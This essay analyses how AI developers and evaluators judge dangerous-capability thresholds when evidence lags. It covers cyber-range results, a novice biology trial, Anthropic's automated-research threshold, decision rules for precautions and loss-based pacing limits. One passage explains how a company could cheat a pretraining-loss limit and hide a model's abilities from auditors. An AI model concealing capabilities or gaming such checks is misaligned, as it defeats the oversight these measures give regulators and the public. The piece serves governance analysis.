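A long chain of steps would explain such a steep rise, since a modest drop in the error rate at each step can turn almost certain failure into reliable success. GPT-6 Astra may also have improved much more at hacking than it did overall. Its abilities are uneven, with a score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. Fable 5.1's overall ECI of 164 is midway between those of Sol and Astra, but that score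 doesn't show whether it could solve the range. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

People with much better information than an index provides were also surprised. AISI had built the range and tested many earlier models, but it misjudged how soon a model would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The range is closer to a real danger than any benchmark, but it is still a simulation. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. The range also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the Astra models more initial access than AISI had intended. Defenders would detect and stop some attacks, and would make repeated attempts riskier. But forty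 attempts at $168 each would cost only about $6,700, so an attacker nobody is watching could afford to use a model with a much lower success rate than Astra's.

### A biology trial that found no difference

Biological danger is harder to test because the usual worry is what a person could do with a model's help. In the novice trials the Frontier Model Forum describes, the important result is therefore how much the model raises people's success rate.

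*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks, even though models had by then been improving for years on almost every general measure of capability.

This is good evidence that those models couldn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, especially with tasks that few people complete. Suppose 5% of novices would finish without a model and 10% with one. If half of the 153 participants had a model, the difference of 5 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the trial would usually fail to detect it. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to detect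 that difference four times out of five.

Laboratory work may also include steps that a model can barely influence. In a hypothetical ten-step procedure, nine steps depend on knowing what to do, and a model's advice raises the success rate on each from 80% to 95%. The tenth depends on manual skill, and novices succeed at it 10% of the time with or without advice. Overall success rises from 1.3% to 6.3%, nearly a fivefold increase, but better advice could not raise it above 10%. In the cyber range, by contrast, the model carried out every step itself, so human skill did not limit its performance.

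The models in the trial are also old. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 ECI points higher than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That improvement may have made little difference to novices if their main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, but a large one if it was bad or incomplete advice. Finding out would take another trial with current models.

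## How should a threshold be called when the evidence lags?

Evaluators can watch a model try to break into a network, or compare how novices perform in a laboratory with and without a model's help. It is harder to test whether AI speeds up AI research, because the danger lies in how fast a whole company improves its models. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for this speedup. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on models it expected to build rather than those it had observed.

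Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns pace, and has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two.
2. AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
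3. The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The baseline is progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic judges this baseline by both the progress it would expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen.

Unlike a test of single models, a test of pace can catch AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome they are meant to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated automated-research threshold among the changes to the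 policy.

### The record from August to November

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the versions. The table combines these versions with Anthropic's other documents and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

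| Date (2026) | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, covering models up to 15 July | Progress is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model speeds up research in line with current trends |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
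| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two positions are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5.2 in September and found a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

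The August report is harder to reconcile with METR's review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the report's private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

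No available measurement was precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2. METR's November estimate from the AECI was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, that interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. To be confident of a doubling, Anthropic would have had to measure a factor of about 2.5, which would put the bottom of an equally wide interval at 2. The real uncertainty is larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

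The estimate also depended on which models METR could see. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider relying on public releases would have had a lower, older figure.

Even a perfect index would lag, because the policy compares a year's progress with two years' progress. If the pace doubles on 1 January, progress over the past twelve months will be only 1.5 times the baseline on 1 July, after six months at each pace, and won't reach 2 until the following 1 January. If the pace instead climbs steadily from 1 to 3 times the baseline over the year, the twelve-month figure reaches 2 when the actual pace is already 3. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Nine months at 1.5 and three at 2 would average about 1.6, so the company could be over the threshold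 at its current pace but well short of it when measured over the past year.

Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on the baseline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much as the baseline for METR's estimate of a doubling, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But progress had not doubled relative to what Anthropic would have achieved in 2026 without AI. Lifland and colleagues attributed only a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, because progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate even without it.

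### The case for and against a forecast

A new model's scores show faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished. Anthropic conceded in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If Anthropic waited for those indicators, its new safeguards would arrive even later.

Safeguards can take a long time to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out on 19 February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. It finished on 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of schedule. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the AECI is rising by about 29 points a year for recent models, which would be about 18 points in that time. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic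 investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

The main objection is that outsiders can't check a private forecast. The filing doesn't identify the expected models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish them. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is legitimate, but readers can see little of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

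Forecasts of acceleration also have a poor record. Judged by METR's estimate, the AI Futures Project's August model was much too low, and so was the forecast of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Because both forecasts were too low, their errors are more a reason to distrust the exact numbers than a reason to wait.

Discretion is a more serious problem. If a company can call a threshold based on the progress it expects, it can also decline to call one because it expects slower progress, and outsiders would find either decision equally hard to challenge. A prospectus also gives companies a reason to disclose early, because they can face lawsuits over risks they leave out. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

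Whether a forecast is good enough depends on what action it is used to justify. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record more of its AI development work, do more security research, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. These measures cost Anthropic money but would be useful even if the acceleration turned out smaller than expected. A rule that halted training across the industry would need stronger evidence, because a mistake would do far more harm, much of it to others.

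### An alarm rule

This trade-off can be written down. Suppose full safeguards take six months to build, and in the meantime a developer can take a precaution that works immediately, such as slowing training or restricting who may use its newest model. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the loss it would avoid if the crossing came during those six months, and *p* the probability that it does. The precaution costs *C* whatever happens. Going without it costs *pL* on average. The developer should therefore act when

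*pL > C, or p > C/L*

This is the comparison a bank regulator makes when deciding whether to demand more capital during a credit boom.

Say the median forecast puts the crossing 12 months away and *C/L* is 0.1. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 months, the six-month lead time ends 1.2 standard deviations before the median. The probability of a crossing within the lead time is 11.5%, which is above *C/L*, so the developer should act. With a standard deviation of 2 months, the lead time ends three standard deviations before the median, so the probability falls to 0.1% and the developer should wait.

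So two forecasters can agree on the median date and disagree about what to do, with the less certain one acting first. That runs against the common argument that an uncertain forecast is a reason to wait. For a normal distribution, the developer should act once the median is closer than

*lead time + zσ*

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast and *z* depends on the cost ratio (1.28 for a ratio of 0.1). With a lead time of six months, this gives:

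| Cost ratio, C/L | Act when the median is within (σ = 2 months) | Act when the median is within (σ = 5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.7 months | 17.6 months |
| 0.1 | 8.6 months | 12.4 months |
| 0.3 | 7.0 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.5 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 5.0 months | 3.4 months |

Uncertainty favours earlier action only when the precaution costs less than half the loss it would avoid. In the last row it favours waiting.

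The 11.5% in the example is unreliable because it depends on the early tail of the distribution, which forecasters know least about. Crossing dates tend to have a longer tail on the late side. If the time until the crossing follows a lognormal distribution instead, with the same median and standard deviation, the chance of a crossing within six months is 3%, and the developer should wait.

Even with a precise trend, a developer could be right to act if it isn't sure where the danger begins. Suppose the confident forecaster, whose standard deviation is two months, sees a 15% chance that the danger begins at a lower level, with a median crossing date five months away. The probability of a crossing within six months then rises from 0.1% to 10.5%.

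The calculation changes when the developer is deciding whether to start building the safeguards. They will be ready in month 6 if work starts now, or in month 9 if it starts after a review in three months. The delay does harm only if the threshold is crossed between those dates. The probability of that is 16% with the wide forecast and 6.5% with the narrow one. Delay probably saves little, since the developer expects to need the safeguards anyway. If the saving is 2% of the loss, both forecasters should start building now, but only the one with the wide forecast should also restrict its models.

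### What false alarms cost

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would avoid a loss of $10 billion. A developer that acts every time the probability is 11.5% will be wrong 88 or 89 times in 100. The 100 alarms cost $100 billion and avoid about $115 billion in losses, so the rule saves slightly more than it costs. If the avoidable loss were actually $8 billion, the developer would lose money by following the rule.

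Each false alarm can also make people less willing to heed the next one. If *K* is the cost of that lost trust, and the developer pays it whenever no crossing follows, the rule becomes

*p > (C + K) / (L + K)*

If *K* is $2 billion in this example, the required probability rises from 10% to 25%, and the developer with the wide forecast should wait after all. Nobody has measured *K* for AI warnings, but it is unlikely to be zero. A company that warns of imminent danger every few months and then releases its models as usual will soon have trouble persuading a government to act.

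Delay has other drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should slow down but not stop altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would forgo its benefits. Amodei also expects powerful AI to be among the best tools for defending against misused AI. A false alarm at a careful company could therefore leave less careful ones ahead and defenders with weaker tools. *C* should include these drawbacks, although a company will find its own lost revenue easier to count.

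At the other extreme, the rule stops being useful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, the required probability is 0.1%, and even the confident forecaster with a median a year away should act. Someone who expects a catastrophe on that scale would almost always act under this rule, so the date forecast hardly affects the decision. Many disagreements about whether to slow AI development are probably about *C/L* rather than dates.

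### Safety margins

The simplest way to allow for lag is to set the warning score below the score expected of a dangerous model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies behind the leading developers, has each company publish two kinds of benchmark score. If a model scores below the lower one, the company is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The upper score is the company's best estimate of what a model with the capability would get. The gap between the two is a safety margin.

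The alarm rule suggests how wide the margin should be. With a six-month lead time, a standard deviation of 5 months and a cost ratio of 0.1, the developer should act when the median crossing is 12.4 months away. At 15 AECI points a year, roughly Anthropic's earlier pace, that margin is about 15 points, and at 29 points a year it is 30. A margin fixed in points before the acceleration would now give only half the warning, so it makes more sense to define the margin in months and recalculate the points as the pace changes.

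Wider margins cause more false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart, so if the two indices' points are of similar size, a 30-point margin covers several generations of models, most of which don't pose the danger in question. Those false alarms can be tolerable if crossing the lower line only leads to more testing.

### Indicators that trigger tests

Under METR's draft, a company first tests its models on benchmarks that are easy to run. If a model scores above the cutoff on any of them, the company begins full capability evaluations. It repeats these evaluations whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. If the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it halts further frontier development.

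Suppose again that the precaution costs $1 billion, the loss is $10 billion and the probability of a crossing within the lead time is 11.5%. Acting straight away costs $1 billion, and waiting costs $1.15 billion on average. Suppose also that a test gives a warning in 80% of cases where the crossing is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. The company gets a warning and takes the precaution 18% of the time, at an average cost of $0.18 billion. It misses a crossing 2.3% of the time, at an average cost of $0.23 billion. The total is $0.41 billion, about $0.59 billion less than acting straight away, so the test is worth buying at any price up to that difference. Compared with acting straight away, the test also cuts the chance of an unnecessary precaution from 88.5% to about 9%.

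The saving depends on having the test ready when the trigger is reached. AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build, which would use up most of a six-month lead time. A negative result is reassuring only if evaluators tried hard to get the model to succeed. In its draft, METR asks for the kind of effort a malicious user with full access might make, including extra training on the harmful task.

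Companies may also need to retest more often. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, as Heim and Koessler, and Ho and colleagues, estimated, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and quadruples in about five months. The two conditions in METR's draft, a fourfold increase in effective compute and the passage of six months, then require a test at about the same time. At twice that pace, effective compute would quadruple in less than three months, and a company that tested only every six months would test about half as often as the compute condition requires.

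METR notes that the draft may be inadequate for the most advanced developers. The draft lets a company argue that its model is safe because a similar model has already passed an evaluation, but a company in the lead has no such model to cite.

### Combining early and late indicators

Combining several indicators can reduce either false alarms or missed crossings, but usually increases the other. Suppose two indicators each give a false alarm 10% of the time and miss 30% of crossings, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to signal a crossing cuts false alarms to 1% but raises missed crossings to 51%. Requiring only one cuts missed crossings to 9% but raises false alarms to 19%. Correlated errors make both combinations more like a single indicator, which limits the value of combining two benchmark indices.

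Combining indicators from different stages of the work helps more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power. AI's share of the research could give early warning that AI development is speeding up. The quality of oversight indicates readiness, which helps in deciding how much protection is still missing.

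Early indicators have a looser connection to the threshold. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that models were improving only twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra explains how both figures could be right. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods, and AI was speeding up only the methods. Compute grows fourfold a year and better methods raise efficiency sixfold, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute requires methods to improve about 2.8 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so a 2.8-fold speed-up takes about eight times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure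 to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

The square root is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.3, a 12-fold increase in labour makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast. If the power is 0.7, progress is 3.6 times as fast. Both figures would be lower if they accounted for easy discoveries running out. The same poll result could therefore mean that progress is well below the threshold or far above it.

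Some early indicators also approach their maximum. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. A share already close to 100% can hardly rise further, no matter how much faster research becomes.

### Forecasts that others can score

A forecast is more credible if someone could later show it was wrong. "We expect to meet the threshold" has no deadline, so no outcome would refute it. Anthropic could instead give a probability that the AECI will rise by at least a stated amount by a stated date, and say what share of the rise it expects to come from AI.

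If the company gave the rise an 80% chance, its Brier score would be 0.04 if the rise happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 either way. One result shows little, so the company would need to forecast several quantities every few months. METR's draft already has developers share estimates of when they will reach their thresholds with an outside auditor every three to six months.

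Forecasts can stay confidential even if their scores are published. METR has seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and could publish only the scores once the results are in. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the next determination without learning anything that could help a competitor. Published scores would also expose a company that repeatedly called thresholds too early, which the present arrangement doesn't do.

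### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki has proposed that AI developers agree on limits, based on perplexity (the exponential of pretraining loss) and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. If developers kept to such limits, they would control when they crossed them, and nobody would need to forecast the date.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Pretraining loss is hard to compare across companies, doesn't correspond to particular dangers, misses progress made after pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem with a shared set of test text.

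They add that companies could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps train the model further to uncover abilities the company had hidden.

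A more basic objection is Kaplan's point that loss tends to set a minimum for capability but not a maximum. Larsen and colleagues share this concern. They think it is plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for a company to build a Superhuman AI Researcher through later training alone, and that such a system could then build smarter models despite the limit.

Progress can also build up under a limit. Suppose developers hold loss steady for a year while their researchers keep finding improvements at OpenAI's recent pace. The first model trained after the limit ends could have a loss 0.156 lower. If training takes four months, a year's progress would arrive in those four months. Someone could leak or steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well, though compliance would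 be harder to check than a loss figure.

They still support the proposal without that addition, because it would slow development and give companies a common standard to improve. In their view, stored-up progress makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. A year's delay could be worth a rapid catch-up if people use it to build working safeguards, but otherwise it would only postpone the danger.

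False alarms are a problem here too. If a loss of 0.70 turns out to be harmless, a limit there needlessly delays useful models, and the companies that obey it fall behind those that don't. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about choosing the wrong level, because they think there are already enough reasons to slow down. Someone who doubts those reasons would want evidence about what a model at 0.70 could do before agreeing to stop there.

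Anthropic is considering limits on pace rather than on a single measure. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to have a policy framework on the speed of development by January 15, 2027. With a limit on pace, regulators would not have to name the loss at which danger begins, but they would have to measure acceleration promptly, and in November METR's estimates for Anthropic still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
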